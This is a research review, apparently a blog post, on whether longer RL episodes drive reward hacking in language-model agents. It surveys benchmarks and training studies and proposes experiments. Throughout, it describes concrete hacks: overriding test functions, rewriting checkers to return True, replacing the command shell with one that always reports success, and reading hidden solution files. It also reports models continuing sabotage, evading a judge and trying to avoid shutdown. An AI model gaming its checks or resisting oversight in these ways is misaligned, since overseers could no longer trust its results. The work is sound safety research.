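Across 13 models, hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. It jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then leveled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Thaman attributes the jump to how the fifth step is graded. Agents can check their own output on the first four steps, but the fifth uses hidden data or measurements that they can't reproduce. Chains of five therefore differ from shorter ones in more than length. The grading may not fully explain the jump, because a separate set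 of small chained tasks, apparently without such hidden checks, showed a similar trend at lower rates.

The sample was also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so its hacking rate at a given length could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. With 65 chains per length across all the models, a rate of 8.1% is about five hacked chains. The rise is plausible, but there are too few data to determine its exact shape.

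The benchmark's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is stronger evidence, because the two models share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 mainly learned to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 hacked in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference appeared in all four kinds of work.

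R1-Zero hacks more than V3, which agrees with the increases that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found after reinforcement learning in other open models. But the two DeepSeek models differed in all their training after pretraining, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero may hack more because of what it learned from reinforcement learning, or partly because it was never trained on the examples that V3 imitated. In either case, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episode length.

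### Hacking once, then again

An agent may also need several tasks to find a hack it can then repeat. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hacks in text games, including files that contained the solution and bugs in the game code. The software automatically flagged any agent that read a planted file or used a planted bug, so no judge had to interpret the log. This makes detection reliable, but an agent's motive can still be unclear, because some prompts did not forbid reading other files and an agent might open one out of curiosity.

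In one experiment, agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered everything from earlier games. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such sequences. The first hack often came only after several games, but an agent that had hacked once almost always did so again. Two other models never hacked in this setup.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that an agent that found the solution file in the fourth game does not have to search for it in the fifth. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, because agents hacked less when the file was hidden more deeply. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the prompt gave the file's location, and never when they had to find it. They were willing to use the file, so the obstacle was evidently the search.

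An experiment that resets the agent's memory after each game would miss most of this pattern. During training, though, the model's weights can partly replace memory. If the file stays in the same location, one rewarded discovery makes the same search more likely in later batches, even though each rollout starts afresh. If the location changes, the model has to learn a general habit of searching, which takes more steps.

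Information can also persist between agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on another company over several days, and that this required many agents and sustained interaction.

### Length, difficulty and opportunity

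These results link longer tasks with more hacking, but longer tasks are usually harder as well, and they tend to expose more files, tools and checks that an agent can exploit. They also offer more occasions to hack. If an agent has a constant chance *h* of starting a hack at each step, the chance that it starts at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the chance of hacking is the same at every step, a rate of 13.8% over 2,347 steps, the median length in *SWE-Marathon*, corresponds to about one hack per 16,000 steps. In a ten-step episode, the same agent would start a hack only 0.06% of the time, so it would look about 200 times less likely to hack even though its inclinations were the same. The true chance is probably not constant, because some agents hacked only when they got stuck, which would make the short episode even less informative.

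Difficulty alone seems to increase hacking. Thaman made harder versions of the benchmark's steps, with more data and tighter budgets but the same opportunities to cheat. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23. Average hacking rates did not fall for any of the 13 models, and rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase, taken by itself, is not statistically significant. Honest solutions also became longer, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

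Roth and colleagues come closer to separating task length from difficulty, although that was not their aim. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, which also made the games shorter. Across their three games, most models hacked more as difficulty rose. If Wordle followed this trend, most models hacked more in the shorter games. A tight limit in training could have a similar effect.

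The opportunity to hack matters at least as much as task length. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files and tightened the checks, the average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. All the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are long, but agents submitted bypasses on only 10 of the 20. Desai and colleagues found that attempts clustered on tasks that involved rebuilding existing software, which often come with reference material.

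METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, which it says reflects difficulty rather than how long an AI agent works. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and roughly ten times that if it counts as success.

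A difference this large suggests that much of the cheating happened on tasks that take people a long time. But the model was also least likely to solve those tasks honestly, so the result cannot show whether length or difficulty led to the cheating. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the higher figure is far above that.

In an earlier study, appended to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied how long agents worked on them. The agents optimized GPU kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then tested whether any speedup carried over to training a full model. The share of tasks with an apparent speedup but no real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

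This is the most direct evidence here that more time leads to more misleading results on the same task, but it does not show that agents became more inclined to cheat. A kernel had to appear faster before it could count as a hack, and with more steps, more kernels could meet that condition. The software also kept selecting programs by their apparent speed, which favors inflated measurements over real improvements as the search goes on.

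These experiments all varied how long already trained models could work on a task, but none trained otherwise identical models with different episode lengths. An agent that hacks at step 1,505 might have learned to do so in equally long training episodes. Or it might have learned a general habit of exploiting graders in short episodes, and hacked late only because the longer task gave it time to get stuck and find a way to cheat.

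## What small-scale safety experiments found under short limits

Small groups that train their own models to hack could vary the length limit during training, but most kept one limit throughout. One project tried both single-turn and multi-turn training, but it changed other settings too and gave no separate figures for each. None of these experiments isolates the effect of length, but comparing what models learned under different limits gives some idea of whether length explains what they did not learn.

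### One-step hacks in a single response

Short limits don't prevent one-step hacks. According to *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned the test override in every run without a countermeasure, even with Aria Wong's 1,536-token limit and its reasoning mode off. After training, about 79% of its answers to test problems used the override to pass a wrong program, and another 14% combined the override with a correct program. Training had always used `run_tests()` as the grading function, but the test prompts drew the function's name from a list of ten, so the model had learned to replace whichever function the prompt named.

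In that 14% of answers, a correct program and an override both fit within 1,536 tokens, so lack of room does not explain why the model added the override. In some runs, correct programs became rarer toward the end as plain hacks took their place. This would probably happen under any limit, since the override alone earns full reward. The limit may still have mattered on harder problems. The model solved only about 20% of the training problems at the start, and that figure does not show how many of the rest it could have solved with more tokens and its reasoning switched on.

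A low limit may also make a countermeasure look better than it is. In one run, Wong's software discarded every response that a judge model flagged as a hack. As the judge began to flag nearly everything, the average response grew sharply to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was wrong more often than right on the longest responses. Wong treats this as a possible case of the model learning to evade the judge, and one run can't support a much stronger claim. Responses could not grow much further under the limit of 1,536 tokens, but they could have under a limit of 32,000, and a judge that worked in short runs might then have failed.

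In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters under a similar limit, one response of up to 2,048 tokens. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and it returns both files. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the checker so that it always returns `True`, or change the target to a number it can reach. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

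One of those six was Qwen3-4B, the same model that learned to hack in Wong's environment. Both experiments gave it one response and roughly the same number of tokens, so the limit probably doesn't explain the difference, but the difficulty of the honest task might. Wong's model failed most of its programming problems at first, so it could earn little reward without the override, whereas the models that stayed honest in *Countdown-Code* earned increasing reward from correct answers. The training settings also differed, and Khalifa and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it answered.

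Response length could still affect hacking in *Countdown-Code*. In one published example, a model tries several combinations of numbers, finds none that work, and then rewrites the checker. An honest response also has to copy out the whole checking function, which the hack replaces with one line. The models that Setlur and colleagues trained on a version of this game did better with more tokens, so a higher limit would probably let models solve more of the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results don't show whether raising it would reduce hacking.

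### More turns and little hacking

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment called djinn, with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the checker calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the program, so the program can swap those inputs for ones with known answers. Each problem description contains a hint disguised as a specification, log or error message, and a model could in principle use it to work out the exploit.

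The team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried both single responses and several turns with feedback on the first attempts, and they varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In an example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the increase in this measure came from honest programs with bugs that a weak checker missed.

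More turns were therefore not enough to produce hacking, but this is a weak test of whether longer rollouts lead to it. The post doesn't give token or turn limits. The extra turns also let the model revise its answer after feedback, which is different from letting it explore a machine and look for the checker. They would help little with an exploit that the model could carry out in one response.

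EleutherAI suspects the model family is responsible. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. A limit on rollouts can't have caused the difference in unprompted use, because supervised fine-tuning uses prepared examples instead of rollouts.

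The model family can't be the whole explanation either, since Wong's Qwen3-4B learned its hack within 100 steps. The variety of exploits probably matters too. Wong's override works on every problem, whereas a hack that fools one djinn checker may fail on the other 25. The 46 or so hacks expected in one of Wong's runs would all reinforce the same behavior. The same number in a djinn run, spread evenly over 26 types, would give fewer than two examples of each. A model that doesn't generalize from one exploit to another would then have almost nothing to learn from, however many turns it had.

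### Prior knowledge of the hack

Prior knowledge is the best-supported alternative to length as an explanation, because Khalifa and colleagues changed what a model had seen before reinforcement learning and kept the later training the same. They first fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model, all of which had passed the checker. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini produced unprompted, apparently when it could not find a correct answer.

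Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It still hardly hacked after fine-tuning on solutions that included hacks, but reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate to 96%, measured on its most likely answer to each problem. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Both runs had a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so the limit does not explain why the model learned to hack in only one of them.

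The examples also influenced which hack the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Three small models started hacking later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly hacked even after fine-tuning on solutions that included hacks.

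The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, varied the models' prior knowledge in a larger experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on competition programming problems. They left three loopholes open, so the model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit the program with a success code before the tests run, or add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed". The token limits are in the project's released configuration files, not in the post.

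In one setup, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt left the hacks out, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts. With the descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not, even though the researchers used larger groups and looser clipping to encourage exploration. Because of a configuration error, the researchers also ran the document-trained models with the descriptions in the prompt. All four then learned to hack, so the GPT-OSS models seem to have needed the descriptions rather than more room to explore.

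Problem difficulty also mattered. To get consistent hacking, Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems and kept those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%. A token limit that cuts off honest solutions could similarly make one-step hacking easier to produce.

### Hacking without much wider misalignment

Several of these experiments also tested whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack in the company's training environments went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with open models and only partly succeeded.

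The main measure was the average rate of misaligned behavior over six evaluations. It ranged from 4.0% to 6.4% in the most misaligned runs with hacks described in the prompt, and from 5.7% to 12.8% in runs that relied only on synthetic documents. The 12.8% came from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and 10.8 points of it came from a single evaluation, Frame Colleague, in which the model behaved badly in 65% of samples. The same model also became slightly more misaligned when trained with the loopholes closed, which makes the increase harder to attribute to hacking.

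Short hacks alone can't explain the weaker result, because Golechha and colleagues used the same three hacks as MacDiarmid and colleagues, each only a few lines of code. Strong misalignment in Anthropic's models didn't require long or elaborate hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found emergent misalignment after training on short hacks. It used 103 programming problems with false tests that a model can pass by exiting early or storing the expected answers. Misalignment appeared even when the model had first trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Anthropic hasn't published the details of its environments, so its models may still have trained on longer episodes, with more activity around each hack.

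Allowing more actions per episode did not increase misalignment in the multi-turn experiments. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B in programming environments with up to 32 tool calls per episode. Training lasted 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight episodes per task, or 16,000 episodes in all. They tested the model on new problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. In a separate test for emergent misalignment, no more than 0.5% of answers were egregious after any of the training runs, though the model took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplace scenarios.

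Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model that had first learned a set of written rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation. After training in the hackable environments, two of these versions hacked in 52% and 13% of the same tests. When they were instead trained for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, they hacked in 0.5% and 6.4%. This suggests that the models learned to hack because hacking earned reward, and that multi-step programming work alone has much less effect. However, the control had only one run per version, and its tasks differed from the hackable ones in other ways besides the loopholes.

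The versions trained on the written rules also hacked more when the researchers took away their tools and let them answer directly, so the hacking carried over from long episodes to a shorter format. Low-budget runs rely on transfer in the opposite direction, from short training episodes to long tasks, which this experiment did not test.

The team that built these environments had earlier used them to train GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, another large open model. Both learned a wide range of hacks without documents or prompts describing the loopholes. In one set of tasks whose tests were hard to overwrite or special-case, GPT-OSS learned to replace the machine's command shell with a program that always reports success. Yet both models scored near zero on the six kinds of evaluation that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one on which Kimi K2.5 already misbehaved before training.

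The table sets the limits beside some of the other differences. The rollout counts follow from the published training settings.

| Experiment | Models | Limit | Hacks available | Information about the hacks | Rollouts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | 1,536 tokens, one response | 1 | Name of the grading function | 51,200 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Eight models, 3B to 8B | 2,048 tokens, one response | 2 | Checker visible; some runs add examples | Up to 160,000 |
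| EleutherAI | Qwen3 8B and 14B | One or several turns; limits not given | 26 | Disguised hints | Not given |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | In released configuration | 3 | Prompt, documents or both | Not given |
| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 32 tool calls | Varies by task | Tests visible in some tasks | 16,000 |

No two rows differ only in length. The amount of training doesn't explain the pattern on its own either, because GPT-OSS-20B learned to hack in the run with the fewest rollouts, while six of Khalifa's eight models didn't learn to hack in runs with up to ten times as many. The amount can still matter within an experiment. In several of the UK AI Security Institute's long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and further training then taught it to hack again, more reliably than before. Stopping during the collapse would have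 left a model that barely hacked.

The model itself is a more convincing explanation for the weak misalignment than episode length, at least for Olmo. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment that involved no reinforcement learning episodes here. Its average score rose by only about 4 points. The small increase suggests that the model is hard to misalign broadly, or that these evaluations detect little of the change.

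GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 are different, because both did become misaligned when the team that built the environments fine-tuned them on insecure code. For these models, the explanation has to lie in how reinforcement learning differed from that fine-tuning. The team considered whether its environments were too varied, since using the same hack everywhere might teach a model that it is a cheater, while learning dozens of hacks might teach it only a set of techniques. The team acknowledges that it came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation also fits poorly with the UK AI Security Institute's runs, which had only three hacks, all reusable on any problem, and still produced inconsistent misalignment.

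Another possible explanation is the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. With a higher penalty, the Institute's Olmo models often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then hacked anyway. Golechha and colleagues suspect that hacks learned this way, without explicit reasoning, spread less to other behavior. But when the prompt described the hacks, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 also trained without a KL penalty and showed almost no broader misalignment, so removing the penalty is evidently not enough to cause it.

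Prior knowledge could also matter, because documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of behavior, and perhaps to associate that behavior with bad intentions. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 saw no such documents in the project. The documents are not necessary, though, since some misalignment also appeared in runs that only described the hacks in the prompt. These explanations are hard to separate, but length is unlikely to be the main cause, because misalignment followed a few lines of code in other experiments.

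### Trying one exploit and stopping

Length more plausibly explains how GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 behaved in unfamiliar environments. They attempted hacks more often than before training, but they often stopped after their first exploit attempt, even when it failed. In a maze task, they rarely searched the file system for the program that calculated the reward, but they exploited it successfully when they found it. In a number-guessing task, they used the highest-reward action when they came across it but seldom explored enough to find it.

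The team suggests that this lack of exploration might come from a slight length penalty in training, or that the models might have generalized very little. A slight penalty can have a large effect in GRPO if the software divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group hack successfully and earn 1, and the software subtracts 0.01 from the four that searched longer. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the short rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1. Those are the same advantages as in a group where four rollouts succeed and four fail. Once hacking becomes reliable, the penalty can dominate the update and train the model to stop searching sooner.

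Other observations suggest that the penalty was not the only cause. In environments like those used in training, the same models tried several strategies until they found a hack that succeeded, so the penalty had not removed their persistence altogether. In some of the new environments, they misunderstood what would earn reward, so a longer search might not have helped. The two models also trained mostly on software engineering tasks, which may have taught them where to look for loopholes in code but not elsewhere.

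## How to test whether a short-run result holds at greater length

If a hack appears in a short run, as Wong's test override did, training can teach it under that limit, and a longer run isn't needed to establish this. If a multi-step hack doesn't appear, it may have lacked room, never come up or got no credit for its early steps. The short run alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence about hacks that need more room. Small groups can often test which explanation is right for about what the original project cost.

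### Varying the limit on a fixed task

The most direct test is to train the same model on the same problems under several length limits. The researcher must also decide what else to keep equal. Suppose each update uses 256 rollouts, which average 1,500 tokens under a low limit and 12,000 under a high one.

| Kept equal | Updates, low limit | Updates, high limit | Tokens, low limit | Tokens, high limit |
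|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 200 | 200 | 77 million | 614 million |
| Tokens | 200 | 25 | 77 million | 77 million |

Giving both runs the same number of updates shows how length changes what the model learns in a given number of training steps. Nohara and colleagues used this control to compare length penalties. However, the high-limit run then uses eight times as many tokens, which gives the model far more text in which to stumble on a hack. Giving both runs the same number of tokens shows what the model learns on a fixed token budget, but it can make long rollouts look safe. In Wong's runs, hacks took 80 to 100 updates to outnumber correct answers, and here the high-limit run would stop after 25.

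Keeping both the number of updates and the number of tokens equal would mean cutting the batch from 256 rollouts to 32, which changes the training in another way. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can perform better early on but level off at a lower performance. It is simpler to train each run for the same number of updates at a constant learning rate, save the model regularly and log the tokens generated so far. The researcher can then also compare saved models at equal token counts without more training.

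The result can also depend on when training stops. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared GRPO with a self-distillation method, SDPO, after cutting the token limit from 20,480 to 4,096. SDPO led on the training problems at first, probably because it wrote shorter answers and more of them finished. GRPO later caught up on those problems, and it did better on two competition benchmarks, so early training scores favored the weaker method. Khatri and colleagues could forecast the later part of a run from a curve fitted to the first half, but they excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours from the fit, which is over 100 times the length of one of Wong's basic runs. A small group therefore can't rely on such a forecast and should publish the whole training curve.

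A study should also publish the truncation rate throughout training, as *PAEC* (2026) does for its limit of 3,072 tokens, which its researchers chose because they lacked compute. Suppose 30% of responses finish and hack, 30% finish honestly, and 40% hit the limit. Half of the finished responses are then hacks. If a higher limit lets the truncated 40% finish honestly, that share drops to 30%, although the model hacks as often as before. Reporting the hacking rate both among all responses and among finished ones avoids this confusion. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports both rates for its marker phrase, and its researchers chose the main measure before reinforcement learning began.

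The loss needs the same care, because it can change the effect of a length limit. When *DLER* trained a 7-billion-parameter model under a tight limit, accuracy kept falling with rewards normalized within each group. With rewards normalized across the whole batch, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at nearly the same response length. A reader told only about the limit and the first result would have attributed the whole drop in accuracy to the limit.

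### An experiment with one short hack and one long one

A small group could combine these controls in one experiment. An agent with a command line would solve programming problems under a limit of 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens per episode. It would be trained with one of two losses, one that divides by response length and one that divides by a constant that is the same at every limit. The two losses would otherwise be identical, including the division by the standard deviation.

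The short hack is the test override. The long hack takes at least four dependent actions and about 4,000 tokens. The agent has to submit a wrong program, find the grader's log, use an identifier in that log to locate the expected outputs, and write a program that returns them, which is the only action that earns reward.

Each hack should work on a separate half of the problems. If both worked on every problem, the model would probably learn the override first, leaving no difference in reward to reinforce the long hack. In each half, some problems should be solvable honestly within 2,000 tokens and others should need 3,000 to 6,000. Comparing the two groups would show whether a low token limit promotes the override by cutting off honest solutions.

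| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A low limit increases overrides only where honest solutions no longer fit | The limit removes the honest solutions that compete with the override |
| Division by length increases overrides at every limit | The loss favors short successes |
| The long hack appears at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens but not at 2,000 | The low limit excluded it |
| The long hack appears at no limit | The model rarely finds it, or its early steps get too little credit |

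Testing two losses at three limits, with three random seeds each, takes 18 runs. If a run costs $60 at the lowest limit, and cost rises in proportion to average length (1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens at the three limits), the total is about $4,300. Rereading the history on each turn would add to the cost, but the total could still be less than the $7,025 that Wong's project spent on GPUs.

Before training, the group should sample the model at the highest limit and check that honest solutions and both hacks appear at least occasionally. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid games. In one game, the environment penalizes a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. The model settled on the shortcut whether it could see 2 steps of history or 10. It had found the shortcut immediately and,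 by their account, never tried the safe route, so training could not compare the two. The group could see the same behavior at every limit for the same reason. If the long hack is too rare, the group can describe it in the prompt, as the UK AI Security Institute did, provided that every run gets the same description.

### Starting partway through a long task

A researcher can also supply the early steps of a hack, rather than wait for the model to discover them, and see whether training reinforces the rest. In the earlier example of a hack with two rare, independent steps, starting every episode after the first step would cut the expected wait from about 1.2 million rollouts to about 1,100.

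The software replays the opening of a recorded hack and lets the model continue. This works only if replaying the same actions always leads to the same state. *AgentOmnia* (2026) checked this in all its environments before training agents from partial solutions. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start near the end of a successful example and move the starting point back by a fixed number of steps each time the model succeeds reliably. They trained agents on honest household and shopping tasks, but the same procedure would work for a hack.

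If training makes the hack common when episodes start halfway through it but not when they start from the beginning, the reward favors the hack and the model probably has trouble discovering it. If the hack stays rare even when only the last step is missing, either the reward doesn't favor it or the model can't carry it out, and a longer run may not help.

This setup doesn't show whether training would reinforce the supplied steps. Every rollout in the group shares them, so GRPO has no alternative to compare them with. Du and colleagues solve this by sampling several openings and then several continuations of each. An opening's advantage is the success rate of its continuations minus the average over all openings. Suppose half the openings prepare a hack and succeed in six of eight continuations, while the other half don't and succeed in two of eight. The average is 50%, so preparing the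 hack has an advantage of +0.25. A researcher can calculate this without training anything. But the result depends on the current model, and a weak model may gain nothing from preparation that a stronger one could use.

Training from a partway start can also teach the part it skips. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginnings of correct solutions to hard problems and left that text out of the loss. Even when the model trained only on problems with a supplied beginning, it got much better at the same problems without one. A model trained to finish a hack might likewise learn to start it. To find out, the researcher has to test the model from the original starting point before and after training. The choice of partway start also matters. In five example problems, success stayed near zero until the supplied text included a key idea, then jumped.

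Researchers also test finished models by starting them partway through a task. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that none of four Claude models sabotaged research unprompted. When another model had already begun the sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time and Opus 4.7 never. The institute treats the continuation results as less direct evidence because such situations may never arise in real use.

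A model may also notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had models continue transcripts of misaligned actions and then asked them about the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned those turns in 88% of cases. The test had no control for false alarms, so the model may have disowned them partly because the behavior was bad. Recording the opening steps from the model under test, and keeping its usual formatting, should reduce the problem.

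### Chaining small tasks

Long tasks are expensive to run, and Thaman puts the cost of the main benchmark at $5 to $50 per episode with commercial models. The cheaper part of the benchmark has twelve small tasks, such as comparing version numbers or checking a data file against a schema. The software can chain them by feeding one result into the next, so a version comparison might decide which schema the next step uses. The grader recalculates the intermediate results and rejects forged ones. Hacking again increased with chain length, but averaged 2.3% at five steps, compared with 8.1% for the full-size tasks.

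Rates this low require large samples. If 0.5% of single tasks and 2.3% of five-step chains contain a hack, a researcher needs about 660 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many is feasible because the tasks are small and the model runs on the group's own GPUs.

In the main benchmark, the first step that agents could not check for themselves came fifth, so the effect of such a step is confounded with the effect of chain length. Small chains can also help separate the two. A researcher could build short and long chains, each with and without one such step. If adding the step increases hacking at both lengths, but greater length does not, the step would explain the benchmark's jump in hacking.

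Chains are useful in training too. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains, but it actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Training only on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains to 39.4%, while training on chains that gradually lengthened to five problems raised it to 58.5%. Accuracy on single problems therefore predicted accuracy on chains poorly, and a hacking rate extrapolated from single steps could be just as inaccurate.

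Chaining could also favor a hack. The untrained model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains, so about 56% of groups of sixteen rollouts would contain no honest success. If one rollout in such a group successfully faked the final answer, it would get all the positive reinforcement. However, a chain of five easy problems can't reproduce what happened in *SWE-Marathon*, where some agents turned to a hack only after hundreds or thousands of steps of honest work.

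### Estimating the rate of a hack before it appears

If researchers knew how likely a rare hack was, they could predict whether it would appear in a longer run without doing that run. EleutherAI estimates such rates with a method it calls reasoning interpolation, in which a copy of the model, fine-tuned on exploits, starts the reasoning and the original model finishes it. The copy trains on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between, so the reasoning it later writes tends to lead toward exploits while still sounding like the original model.

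To correct for these openings, importance sampling estimates the natural rate from *m* attempts as

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *E*ᵢ × *p*(*y*ᵢ) / *q*(*y*ᵢ)

where *E*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* produces an exploit and 0 otherwise, *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing that opening, and *q*(*y*ᵢ) is the copy's. Suppose the copy writes each opening once in 100 tries and the original model once in 10 million. Each exploit then counts as 0.00001. If a fifth of the attempts produce one, the estimated rate is two in a million, which would take about 500,000 ordinary rollouts to observe once.

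EleutherAI tested the estimates on GPT-OSS-20B while teaching it exploits with supervised fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate implies about 0.00015 exploits in a run of 51,200 rollouts, while the measured rate implies about 15, though that rate is rough because it rests on very few exploits. A researcher who trusted the estimate would have expected no hacking. Later estimates were close, except for a few that were not valid probabilities, but by then ordinary sampling could measure the rate.

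The early estimates failed because the copy's reasoning differed from the reasoning behind most of the real exploits. The copy talked about exploiting the grader from the start, but 62.5% of the 56 real exploits at checkpoint 15 looked like accidents, with no mention of exploitation in the reasoning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the general problem under-coverage, meaning that the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's most likely routes to the event. If the estimate for each step of a three-step hack were 100 times too low and the errors multiplied, the estimate for the whole hack would be a million times too low.

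Importance sampling has worked better elsewhere. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), its estimates of how often models give harmful answers, made from 1,000 samples, mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But this comparison can only confirm rates high enough for 10,000 samples to measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. They keep shifting the sampling budget toward partial responses for which the model's internal activity suggests that the event is more likely. This may help with accidental exploits, if the internal activity predicts them at all.

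The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their size. The estimates rose faster over the first few checkpoints in all six cases where an exploit type later became common than in any of the ten where it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. A group could track these estimates as an early warning, but a low estimate does not justify skipping the longer run.

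### Training short and testing long

The cheapest way to check a short-run result is to give the trained model a longer task. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on 1,073 single-turn examples of harmless hacks. In each example, the user asks for something such as a poem or a simple function and says how the answer will be scored, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well.

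The models went on to exploit scoring rules they had not seen before, and GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in unrelated ways, for example by trying to avoid shutdown. In one test, which was much longer than the training examples, the model played chess through a command line. To cheat, it had to read the chess program's code, find a weakness and fake a win in several stages. The trained model tried to hack 94% of the games without any prompting.

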